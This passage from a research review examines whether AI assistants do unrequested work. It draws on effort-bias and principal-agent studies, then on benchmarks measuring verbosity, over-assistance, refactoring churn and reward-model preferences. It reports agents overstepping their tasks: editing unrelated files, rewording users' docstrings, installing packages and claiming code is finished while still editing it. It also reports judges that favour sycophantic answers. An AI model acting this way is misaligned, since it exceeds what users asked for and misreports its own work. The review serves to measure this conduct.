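| Second tea against the first, both unpleasant (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 4.68 |

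Every difference was statistically significant except the one for the unpleasant teas. Most people said that the time or cost should not affect their judgement, but believing this did little to reduce the effect. In the fudge study, 50 of the 60 participants said the machinery should not matter, yet their average scores moved from 3.41 to 5.09 depending on which fudge supposedly came from the expensive machine.

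In the third study, learning a talk's preparation time after watching it affected people's judgements at least as much as before. This suggests that the bias doesn't arise simply because people expect a good talk and so watch it more favourably. Chinander and Schweitzer think that people automatically associate more input with better output because the two so often go together.

Some of this may be reasonable. One of the five questions about each talk asked how well the speaker knew the subject, and someone who has prepared for eight hours probably does know more than a seven-minute talk can show. The effect is harder to justify for fudge, since people had just tasted both samples. The studies were also fairly small, and all four come from one article. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports successful replications of 151 of 274 claims, or about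 55%, from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Chinander and Schweitzer's article is older than those papers, but the figure is a reason not to rely heavily on any single result of this kind.

The results for the unpleasant teas suggest that the bias has a limit. Chinander and Schweitzer propose that a very bad experience makes people think more carefully and rely less on associations. If the same holds for software, a reviewer would still reject a broken patch that looked like hard work, but visible effort could decide between two patches that both seem fine. Chinander and Schweitzer also expect the bias to be strongest when results are hard to evaluate and inputs are easy to see. Asking people to justify their judgements might make it worse, because hours and costs are easy to cite. Their remedy is blind review, in which the evaluator sees the result without knowing what went into it.

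Chinander and Schweitzer's experiments gave people information about effort without changing the product, whereas gold-plating changes the product. The experiments bear on gold-plating only if evaluators take the additions as a sign of effort. An older study that Chinander and Schweitzer describe is closer to gold-plating. Josephs, Giesler and Silvera found in 1994 that people who had done equal amounts of work were more satisfied with it when the researchers had stapled their pages to journals, which made the stack taller. But those people were judging their own work, and might have been less impressed by someone else's stack.

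### What happens when credit and value differ

A biased evaluator changes the work as well as the scores, because employees who know what earns credit can move their effort towards it. Economists have a standard model for this problem. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses what an employer should do when a job has several parts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why many employees receive a fixed wage if performance pay makes people work harder. The usual explanation was that performance pay exposes employees to risk, for example when sales fall through no fault of theirs. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this left too much unexplained. In their model, a fixed wage can make sense even when the employer has good, objective measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives, because pay influences which tasks people work on as well as how hard they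 work. A bonus for the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the parts that aren't.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An employee has ten units of effort to divide between checking the requested work and adding visible extras. Each unit of checking is worth 3 to the client but earns the employee only 1 in credit, because nobody sees a mistake that never happened. Each unit of extras is worth 0.5 to the client and earns 1.5 in credit. If x is the number of units that go into extras, the remaining 10 − x go into checking, and the totals are:

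Value = 3(10 − x) + 0.5x = 30 − 2.5x

Credit = 1(10 − x) + 1.5x = 10 + 0.5x

Every unit that the employee moves from checking to extras adds 0.5 to the credit and takes 2.5 from the value.

| Units on checking | Units on extras | Credit to the employee | Value to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

An employee who is paid according to credit puts all their effort into extras. Their credit rises from 10 to 15, so they appear to have improved by half, but the value to the client falls from 30 to 5. The employee works just as hard as before and each extra is worth something, so the loss comes entirely from the checking that didn't get done.

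Raising the bonus would not help. Suppose the employee also cares about being useful, and gives each point of value a weight s and each point of credit a weight b. A unit of checking is then worth b + 3s to the employee, and a unit of extras is worth 1.5b + 0.5s, so the employee prefers extras whenever b is more than five times s. A large bonus pushes b above that threshold. A fixed wage reduces b to zero, so an employee who cares even slightly about being useful would put all their effort into checking. The employer could instead correct the measure so that checking earns more than 1.5 points of credit per unit, and pay by credit would then produce the full value of 30.

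The example makes extras look more harmful than they are in most real jobs. The tenth round of checking is rarely as useful as the first, so moving some effort from checking to extras would usually lose less. The assumption that total effort is fixed at ten units matters even more. If a bonus for extras persuaded someone to put in an eleventh unit without reducing the checking, the client would gain 0.5. The average benefits that Podsakoff and colleagues found may partly reflect employees who add extras this way.

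### What could carry over to a trained model

Misdirected evaluation could carry over to AI assistants most directly, because it depends on the judge rather than on who did the work. If raters take visible additions as a sign of care, a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score outputs with such additions higher. Only tests on AI outputs can show whether raters do this, and the findings on everyday drawings show that the preference could go the other way. Blind review would also be harder to arrange. An employer can hide an employee's hours from an evaluator, but can't hide the renamed variables and rewritten class, because they are part of the patch being evaluated.

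The problem of displaced effort carries over from employees to AI assistants only where some resource is limited. An employee who helps a colleague loses an hour, but a coding agent can add extras in seconds. The agent may still face limits on the length of its output or on the user's budget. Even without such limits, training could leave an assistant doing too little careful checking. If raters can't tell whether it checked a fix carefully, training on their choices will do little to encourage checking. The reviewer's time is certainly limited, and ten minutes spent on renamed variables leaves ten minutes less for the validation rule.

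Expectations could also rise in preference-based training, because it relies on comparing answers. If every candidate answer includes a summary table, the table no longer sets any of them apart, and a rater who likes extras will choose the one that adds something further. Raters who get used to fuller answers may also come to see a plain one as incomplete. This resembles an office where everyone answers email at night, except that nobody has to feel pressure for it to happen. It continues only if developers keep collecting new comparisons as their models change and raters keep preferring more.

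The findings on exhaustion and family conflict come from people with limited energy and a home life, so they can't be assumed to apply to AI assistants. Fatigue also helps limit excess work in people, because worn-out employees cut back. An assistant that produces too much has no equivalent reason to stop unless its developers or users supply one.

Training also has no counterpart to career motives. An assistant could produce showy work without any wish to impress, so evidence that employees show off is not evidence that assistants do. Employees who do too much bear part of the burden themselves, because they are tired in the evenings and neglect other work, while the burden of an assistant's extra work falls mainly on the user.

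## How much unrequested work do AI assistants do?

Researchers have looked for excess in AI assistants' output by counting characters, comparing patches with a human developer's, recording which files an agent touches and classifying real sessions. None of these studies was designed to detect gold-plating, and their figures differ widely, mainly because they count different things. The measurements closest to unrequested work range from almost none to a little over 10% of ordinary coding tasks. Measurements of length or total editing are much higher, but they include wordiness and work that the user did request.

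### Long answers to simple questions

The simplest test is to ask for something very short and see how much more the assistant writes. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, did this with YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and enough for the request. A response's excess is the number of characters it runs beyond that answer, or zero if it is no longer:

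Excess = max(0, length of response − length of minimal answer)

The prompts include 126 questions about a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 requests for one command or line of code, such as the command that counts the lines in a file. The other 60, such as a row of dots, the word "help" or the number 42, give the assistant little or nothing to work with. The minimal answer to most of these is a short request for clarification. Borisov and colleagues took each model's median excess in each group and averaged the three medians. They ranked 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without a reasoning mode.

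| Model | Overall excess (characters) | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
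| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, was the tersest even though OpenAI had trained it on people's preferences, so such training doesn't always produce long answers. It may still make answers longer, because nobody ran the same prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo before that stage, and the raters behind later models may have preferred different things. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation between release date and excess was only 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

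Small scores on this test are weak evidence of unrequested work. Replying "The capital of France is Paris." instead of "Paris" adds 26 characters, so a median excess of 30 to 50 characters on the factual questions probably means that a model answered in full sentences, which is wordiness at most.

Scores in the hundreds usually mean that the model added something the prompt didn't ask for. When asked for the Git command that displays the status of a project's files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, explained each part of its output, made up a sample of that output and listed several variants of the command. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 named Alexander Fleming, then described the Oxford team that turned penicillin into a drug, the drug's mass production during the war and the 1945 Nobel Prize.

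Whether it is also gold-plating depends on the reader. An excess of 285 characters is about 50 words, which takes perhaps twelve seconds to read, and someone learning Git may find the variants useful. Borisov and colleagues count everything beyond the minimal answer as excess because they chose prompts for which they thought a short answer was best. They decided on the minimal answers by internal review. They thought almost any current model could answer such easy questions, so they didn't check whether the responses were correct, which means a short wrong answer would score well.

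The unclear prompts are the hardest to interpret because a message containing only "42" sets no scope for a reply to exceed. Gemini 3 Flash answered that message with a list that included molybdenum's atomic number, the angle at which rainbows appear and the baseball player Jackie Robinson's shirt number. DeepSeek V3.2 responded to "1" with facts about the number. In its written reasoning, it considered asking what the user meant, then decided to provide information because its instructions were to be helpful, though Borisov and colleagues had given it no such instructions. The episode is suggestive, but it is a single case, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its answer.

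Borisov and colleagues ran every model without a system prompt, the instructions that developers usually put before a conversation. A product's system prompt may tell the model to be brief, so the scores describe default behavior and may not match what people see in an app. Turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect. It cut DeepSeek V3.2's excess from 426 characters to 215 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800.

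### Help before anything has gone wrong

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when they can choose whether to help at all. A small language model played a student working through 1,500 problems, split equally among code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. Four more capable models took turns as its teacher. The teacher had the correct solution and saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send the student a message, but it could send only one.

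The teachers sent a message on 90% of the problems, after seeing on average only 18% of the reasoning. Much of this help was unnecessary, since the student solved 43% of the problems when working alone. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved, and GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, stepped in on all of them. Gemini 3 Flash stepped in less often, particularly in mathematics, where it interrupted only 13% of the solutions that would have been correct.

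In a second version of the test, the teacher saw the student's complete reasoning and final answer, and was told whether the answer was right, before deciding whether to step in. The intervention rate fell to 54% overall, and to under 3% on problems the student got right. Since the student got 57% of the problems wrong, the teachers were still helping with most of the wrong answers. Models can evidently withhold help when they know it is unnecessary. They help too much when they can't yet tell, and most of them then treat helping as the safer choice.

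The design may account for part of this. Reasoning that runs to 1,000 characters gives the teacher about 20 opportunities to step in, and a model with an 11% chance of taking each one would step in on 90% of problems. Repeated opportunities can't explain the results for GPT-5.2 or GPT-OSS-120B, which typically stepped in before they had seen 100 characters. One brain teaser changes the word BEETROOT letter by letter into YOURSELF, and the solution is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 revealed most of this when the student had written only that the sequence started with "BEETRO". When Teo and colleagues showed it 300 characters at a time on the debugging problems, it stepped in after the first piece. Telling it to step in only if truly necessary made no difference.

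Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of them watched the reasoning unfold and half saw the outcome first.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in while watching the reasoning unfold | 74% | 94% |
| Average share of the reasoning seen before stepping in | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when they knew the outcome | 79% | 71% |
| Stepped in on correct work while watching | 37% | 72% |
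| Stepped in on correct work when they knew the outcome | 40% | 0% |

The title's claim that AI assistants overassist therefore holds, relative to people, only while the outcome is unknown. Once both groups knew the outcome, people stepped in more often than the models. Some people praised a right answer or pointed out a faulty step that hadn't affected the result. But the student solved only six of these 30 puzzles, so the figures for correct work come from very few cases. While watching the reasoning unfold, models also revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages, compared with 5.4% for people.

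Across all 1,500 problems, 25.5% of the messages that teachers sent while watching turned a wrong answer into a right one, 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and about 69% made no difference to the result. The help was useful overall, but it didn't reliably improve the student's answers to related new problems.

These messages fit the definition of unrequested work only loosely. The student never asked for help, but each model was told that it was an expert teacher whose goal was to teach the student, and was asked after every piece whether it wanted to step in. A coding agent told to correct one validation rule has no such role. The tendency to act when uncertain may still carry over. An agent that can't tell whether a neighbouring class needs rewriting might rewrite it anyway, though this experiment didn't test that.

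### Patches longer than a developer's

In programming, it is natural to compare an agent's patch with a human developer's patch for the same problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this in *Position*, a paper urging researchers to design coding agents around their users. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and kept only patches that passed its tests. They then removed new files, changes to tests and anything not written in Python, and divided the length of the agent's patch by the length of the developer's.

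For most models the average ratio was between about 1.2 and 1.7, with one outlier at 2.38. Goel and colleagues' figure of 2.33 is above that range, probably because they also counted tests and documentation.

An average ratio can also give the wrong idea of a typical patch. If two patches match the developer's length and a third is 2.5 times as long, the average is 1.5, although two of the three have no excess. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted how many patches were more than 1.5 times as long as the developer's. These made up more than 15% of each model's successful patches but not much more than 30%, so most successful patches were not dramatically longer than the developer's.

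A patch can be much longer than the developer's without containing anything unrequested. A developer who knows the project may fix a bug in one line by calling an existing function, while an agent writes out the same logic in six. To separate the causes, Wang and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label every patch that was longer than the developer's with one or more reasons for the extra length.

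| Reason for the extra length | According to GPT-5 mini | According to Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More code than necessary for the same fix | 57% | 60% |
| Scope creep | 66% | 51% |
| Overly defensive code | 34% | 19% |
| Excessive documentation | 19% | 28% |
| Needless structure, such as extra classes | 9% | 12% |

The scope creep category covers new features, reformatting and changes to unrelated behaviour, so it would include much of what the agent did to the file around the validation rule. The percentages are probably too high, however, because Wang and colleagues told the judges to assume that the developer's patch was minimal and optimal, and required them to name at least one reason. They also told the judges to count any change to a file or function that the developer hadn't touched as scope creep, which would include fixing the bug in a different but equally sensible place.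 The percentages apply only to the longer patches, so the share among all successful patches must be lower.

A second comparison gives a firmer figure. The same two judges looked for differences in how the patched programs behaved, and this time they had the option of answering that there were none. More than 10% of successful patches changed the program's behaviour in ways unrelated to the problem. This figure misses most tidying, because renamed variables, new comments and reformatting didn't count. It does include the unrequested changes most likely to break something, and all of the patches containing them had passed the benchmark's tests.

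About 20% of successful patches lacked some behaviour that the developer's patch included. By this measure, agents did less than the developer more often than they did something unrelated. But the developer's patch is an imperfect guide to what was requested, because developers also add things nobody asked for. An agent that sensibly leaves out such an addition would seem to have missed something.

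### Agents that keep refactoring

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, a simulated user asked coding agents to refactor the same program ten times in a row, without saying what to change, where or why. The experiment covered five models and 60 Java programs, for a total of 3,000 turns. Fifty programs were short implementations of standard algorithms (13 to 229 lines), and ten were highly graded student projects (1,395 to 2,065 lines). The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns, or about 15%.

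The main measure is churn, the number of lines added, deleted or edited, as a multiple of the original program's size. On the short programs, every model reached a churn of several times the original size before its first turn without changes.

| Model | Average turn of first stop, short programs | Churn before the first stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 5 | 8.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.24 | 9.41 |
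| GPT-5.5 | Close to 10 | 9.52 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Close to 10 | 20.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | Never stopped | 30.97 |

A model that stops early can still edit more overall. Claude Opus 4.8 was the first to stop, but it started again when the user repeated the request and added churn of 6.69 in the remaining turns. GPT-5.5 added only 0.40 after its first stop. Opus 4.8's total churn over all ten turns was therefore higher, at about 16 compared with about 10 for GPT-5.5.

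On the student projects, churn before the first stop was far lower, from 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.88 for GPT-5.4. Much of this difference comes from project size. Churn of 0.88 on a 1,700-line project means about 1,500 changed lines, roughly the same as churn of 31 on a 50-line program. Churn also counts a line again each time the agent rewrites it, so churn of 31 doesn't mean that the user received a program 31 times as long.

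Standard measures of complexity and poor design fell sharply after the first round of refactoring, which suggests that the programs had room for improvement. Later rounds brought little further gain, while the parts of the programs became more dependent on one another. The agents also added far more than they removed. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 added an average of 42.1 elements, such as classes and methods, and deleted 6.6. The researchers didn't check whether the programs still worked afterward.

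Agents sometimes edited code in the same turn in which they appeared to say that it needed no further work. On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 71.7% of the turns that contained such a statement. This figure is uncertain because the researchers found the statements by searching for keywords. Across all models, the search picked out 430 of the 454 turns without edits, but also about 167 turns with edits. The researchers counted those 167 turns as false alarms when they assessed the search's accuracy, but as contradictions when they measured inconsistency. Some probably were contradictions, but an agent that makes a real improvement and says the rest of the code is already clean hasn't contradicted itself.

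The user asked for every round, so none of this work was unrequested. The researchers describe their user as a semi-adversarial worst case who doesn't know when to stop. The vagueness of the original requests doesn't explain the editing, because more specific requests, modelled on those of experienced developers, led to more churn before the first stop. The experiment measures compliance. It shows that agents seldom tell a user that the code is finished, but not what they would have added unprompted after a single, clear request.

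### Edits outside the task

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring initiative, because it gave agents narrow tasks and recorded what else changed. Its tasks, about 7,400 built from 115 software projects, each asked an agent to write one function from its description, delete a file, move a function, or run or test a function. The paper tracked eleven kinds of misbehaviour. Several of these, such as invalid code or a failure to read the necessary files, are mistakes unrelated to extra work. The clearest signs of unrequested work are edits to existing files unrelated to the task and new files that the task didn't call for.

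| Agent and model | Writing a function: unrelated files edited | Writing a function: unrequested files left | Running or testing: unrelated files edited | Running or testing: unrequested files left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 41% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 11% | 14.5% |
| smolagents, Qwen3-Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.5% | 0.33% | 13% | 21% |
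| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.17% | 2.83% | 30% | 14.5% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 0.17% | 10.33% | 0% | 78% |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Agno, Qwen3-Coder | 0% | 1.83% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 4.67% | 8.5% | 79% |

Agents that had to write a function almost never edited unrelated files. Agents that had to run or test something changed or added files much more often, but not all of the new files were clearly unrequested. The task allowed an agent to write a separate test script if it needed one, and a user who asks for a test may expect to keep the script. Temporary files that the agent deleted before it finished weren't counted by Do and colleagues, so many of the files that Claude Code left in 79% of these tasks may be ones it needed for the task and didn't delete. Edits to existing files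 are harder to justify when the user only wanted to run or test something. OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash made such edits in 30% of these tasks.

The same combination also changed the software environment more than the task required, for example by installing packages, in 53% of running and testing tasks. A language model judged these cases, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample of 200. That agreement is high enough to take a rate of 53% seriously, but rates of a few per cent are less reliable because the judge's errors could outnumber the real cases.

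Do and colleagues report that agents unintentionally modified the user's input in 50.5% of cases. That figure is for smolagents with GPT-5 on function-writing tasks. The agent was supposed to write the code, so the researchers compared only the docstring, which is the user's description of the function. Docstring changes ranged from 2.17% of tasks for Claude Code to 59.33% for OpenHands with GPT-5. Rewording a description is unrequested, and somebody has to check that it still says the same thing, but it is a much smaller change than rewriting a class. A reader who sees only the 50.5% figure can't tell which of the two happened.

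A low rate of unrequested work isn't always a sign of restraint. Agno with GPT-5 edited no unrelated files when it had to run or test a function, but it also failed to do what the task asked in 98% of cases. An agent that barely starts a task has little chance to exceed it. The three agents that ran the same models also differed widely, which suggests that both the harness and the model have an influence.

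Benchmarks like this can't show how often unrequested edits happen in everyday work, or whether anyone minds them. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, provide evidence on both from an internal coding assistant used by thousands of developers at Meta. They read hundreds of sessions that users had marked with a "Dislike" button and sorted the problems into categories. One was unrequested changes, in which the agent changed something the user hadn't asked it to change, edited unrelated files or left the user to undo such edits. They then used a language model to look for each kind of problem in a random sample of about 42,800 sessions from five weeks of ordinary use.

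It found unrequested changes in 2,833 sessions, or 6.62%. In a comparison of two models, the rate was 6.55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, a statistically significant difference. These rates measure how often a session resembled the ones that had drawn complaints. They are not complaint rates, because most of the sessions came from ordinary traffic and the users may not have complained.

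The true rate could be somewhat lower or a good deal higher. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of the sessions their classifier flagged to be genuine. If exactly 80% were, the genuine cases among them would make up 5.3% of all sessions. The classifier will also have missed some cases. A separate category, failure to follow instructions, covered another 15.95% of sessions and included some excessive editing and over-explanation. Developers also use Meta's assistant to explain and review code, which may not involve any editing. If the sample includes many such sessions, the rate of unrequested changes must be higher in the sessions where the agent does edit.

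This measurement comes closest to gold-plating because the category began with changes that users disliked, so it is less likely to include extras that pleased them. Even so, a user may dislike a change that later proves valuable, or fail to notice one that causes trouble, and Nanda and colleagues didn't measure how much time the changes took. Their results also come from one company, with its own harness and internal code.

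### What the measurements establish together

Assistants do unrequested work, so the first of the four claims is sound. For code, the three most relevant figures are unrelated changes in behaviour in more than 10% of successful patches, unrequested changes in 6.62% of Meta's sessions, and edits to unrelated files in at most 3.17% of function-writing tasks. The figures cover different things on different tasks, but in all three most of the work contained no obvious excess of this kind. At Meta's rate, a developer who runs 20 sessions a week would still see unrequested changes a little more than once a week.

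Smaller additions are much more common. They include background facts in a short answer, extra tests and documentation in a patch, and reworded docstrings. Each takes less effort to read or discard than a rewritten class, and some are useful. A single rate of unrequested work would therefore depend almost entirely on the smallest addition counted.

It is also unclear whether coding agents do more unrequested work than people. The patch comparisons use the developer's own patch as the standard, so the developer's excess is zero by definition, even if that patch includes unrequested work. Only one of these studies, by Teo and colleagues, gave people and models the same task, and the answer there depended on whether they knew the outcome.

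The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both in the refactoring experiment. The other studies stop at models from 2025, and their results conflict on the direction of change. Wang and colleagues found that patches grew longer relative to the developer's among models released between July and December 2025, and Borisov and colleagues found a weak trend towards longer answers. At Meta, however, Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer unrequested changes than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the short programs in the refactoring experiment, GPT-5.5's churn before its first stop was less than a third of GPT-5.4's. Because neighbouring versions can differ this much, the rates measured so far are a poor guide to models released since.

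## Do raters and reward models prefer unrequested extras?

Training can amplify a preference for extra work only if the people or models that compare outputs already prefer it. Suppose an assistant has corrected the validation rule and written a short note about the fix. It could pad the note with sentences that add nothing, explain why the old rule failed, or attach a rewritten class. A rater who prefers the padded note has a length bias. One who prefers the explanation wants more information about the requested fix. Only a rater who prefers the rewritten class favours unrequested work.

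Many studies of preferences measure length, which increases in all three cases. They find fairly consistently that reward models favor longer or more elaborate text more than people do. There is much less evidence on whether either prefers unrequested work.

### Length in ratings and rankings

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that reward models often favour longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues cite several of these studies and suggest that models learn to treat length as a sign of thoroughness.

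The problem also affected public rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the votes into a score for each model. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the site, published a version of the ranking that adjusts for style. Arena explains the method as giving length a score of its own, just like a model:

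P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + w × d)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the models' scores, d is the difference in length between their answers, and w is the influence of that difference, estimated from the votes. Similar terms adjust for headings, bold text and lists. With the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added adjustments for emoji and emotional tone. By September 2025, a rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, was adjusting for length, formatting and loading time.

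Adjusting for length can reverse a result. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to compare two small models with the same reference model. The model trained on the paper's own dataset won 27.55% of its comparisons, against 28.54% for a model trained on a competing dataset, whose answers were about 28% longer. After the adjustment for length, the first model led by 29.02% to 20.17%.

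But an adjustment of this kind doesn't separate padding from substance. If a model's answers are longer because they explain more, the adjustment may also lower its score for the added explanation. To find out what raters respond to, researchers have to change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same.

### How a matched pair isolates one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features in this way: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they generated opinionated questions, and for vagueness they used mostly human-written questions about language research.

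They had GPT-4o answer each question, then rewrite the answer with more of the feature. Comparing the rewrite with the original would be unfair, because GPT-4o may change other wording whenever it rewrites something. So they had it rewrite the altered answer again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Any general effect of rewriting should then appear in both.

The method works only as well as the rewriting. One sample answer lists three benefits of exercise: a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but its version also mentions jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and names a stress hormone. The prose is also clumsier, with phrases such as "muscular fortification". A rater may therefore have chosen the longer version for its extra facts or rejected it for its prose.

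### What people and reward models chose

Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored both answers in each pair. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. For every feature except vagueness, the judges were paid online workers who had to justify their choices in writing. Three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed specialist knowledge, so that result is less independent.

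| What the altered answer had more of | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vague claims | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for lists, which both favored, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Two judges who chose independently, one picking jargon 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices about jargon therefore barely predicted people's choices.

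The result for length is the most relevant to gold-plating. People mostly chose the shorter answers, which goes against the simple theory that they take length as a sign of effort and effort as a sign of quality. The reward models leaned slightly toward the longer ones. The figures appear to come from the 89 length pairs for which people reached a majority, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and 60.1% is barely distinguishable from an even split.

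People's dislike of length was also weaker than the 33.7% figure suggests. The reported agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs. A majority vote hides these splits, so the individual votes must have been closer to even. Developers who collect one vote per comparison would see a weaker preference for short answers than this study reported.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, far more often than people in the matched-pair test did. This is probably because technical terms in ordinary data tend to come with other qualities, such as expert knowledge. A reward model trained only on which answer won may learn to reward the jargon as well as those qualities. In the matched pairs, the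 average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

This suggests that a reward model can favour a feature people don't want if it often accompanies something they do want. Unrequested work could be rewarded in the same way if more capable models write better fixes and also add more extras. The study didn't test this, since all its answers addressed the user's question.

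### Judges that do not favour length

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, showing them two answers and asking which is better. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, three such judges also disagreed with people, most on length and vagueness. They chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

Not every judge favors longer answers, however. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models as judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The judges could declare a tie, which was the right response. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A similar test compared answers that used markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, with the same content in plain prose.

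| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge that leaned noticeably towards concise answers, and its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. The paper's conclusion that judges in general prefer conciseness doesn't fit these figures. Still, a developer who used Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o to compare outputs probably wouldn't reward padding, whereas one who used Llama 3.3 70B probably would.

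The judges did take content into account. In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. Every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. This included the judge that penalized padding, so its choices depended on information and not just length.

Claude Sonnet 4 penalised padding but still favoured markdown. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every model judge except GPT-4o. This appears to conflict with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people like lists as much as reward models do, but the human sample is too small to settle the question, and markdown includes more than lists.

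Yin and colleagues provide a different kind of contrary evidence. To build a dataset for preference-based training, they had a reward model score five answers to each of 5,000 difficult prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer on average than the rejected ones (5,343 characters versus 4,969). They conclude that length was not the main influence on the reward model's scores.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the 7.5% doesn't show that length had little influence. The same model wrote all five answers to the same prompt, so their lengths may not have differed much. Even a strong preference for length would then produce a small gap. The reward model picked the longest of the five 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. Longer answers to hard questions may deserve higher scores, and no people judged these answers,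 so the data can't show whether the reward model was wrong.

### Comments, structure and explanations in code

For code, the closest thing to matched pairs comes from *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differ in commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into small functions), readability or computational complexity. For commenting and modularity, they took existing code that scored low and had a language model write a version that scored high. In one pair, both solutions generate Fibonacci numbers with the same code, but one has a comment above nearly every step.

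The 73 experts rated pairs of solutions, with three experts per pair, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). For the Fibonacci pair, two experts gave a 1, favouring the solution with fewer comments, and the third gave a 5, strongly favouring the one with more.

Such disagreement was common. On average, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.93 points for commenting and 1.81 for modularity. If experts had picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random, the average difference would have been 1.94. The experts had passed a test of recognising these features, so they were probably not guessing. More likely, they had firm but conflicting tastes or imagined different projects. In a separate survey, 25 software engineers said their choices on all these points depend partly on what a project requires.

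If experts disagree this much about comments, no single reward model can match all their preferences. An assistant that adds comments to every function will please some developers and annoy others, so whether those comments are gold-plating depends on the user.

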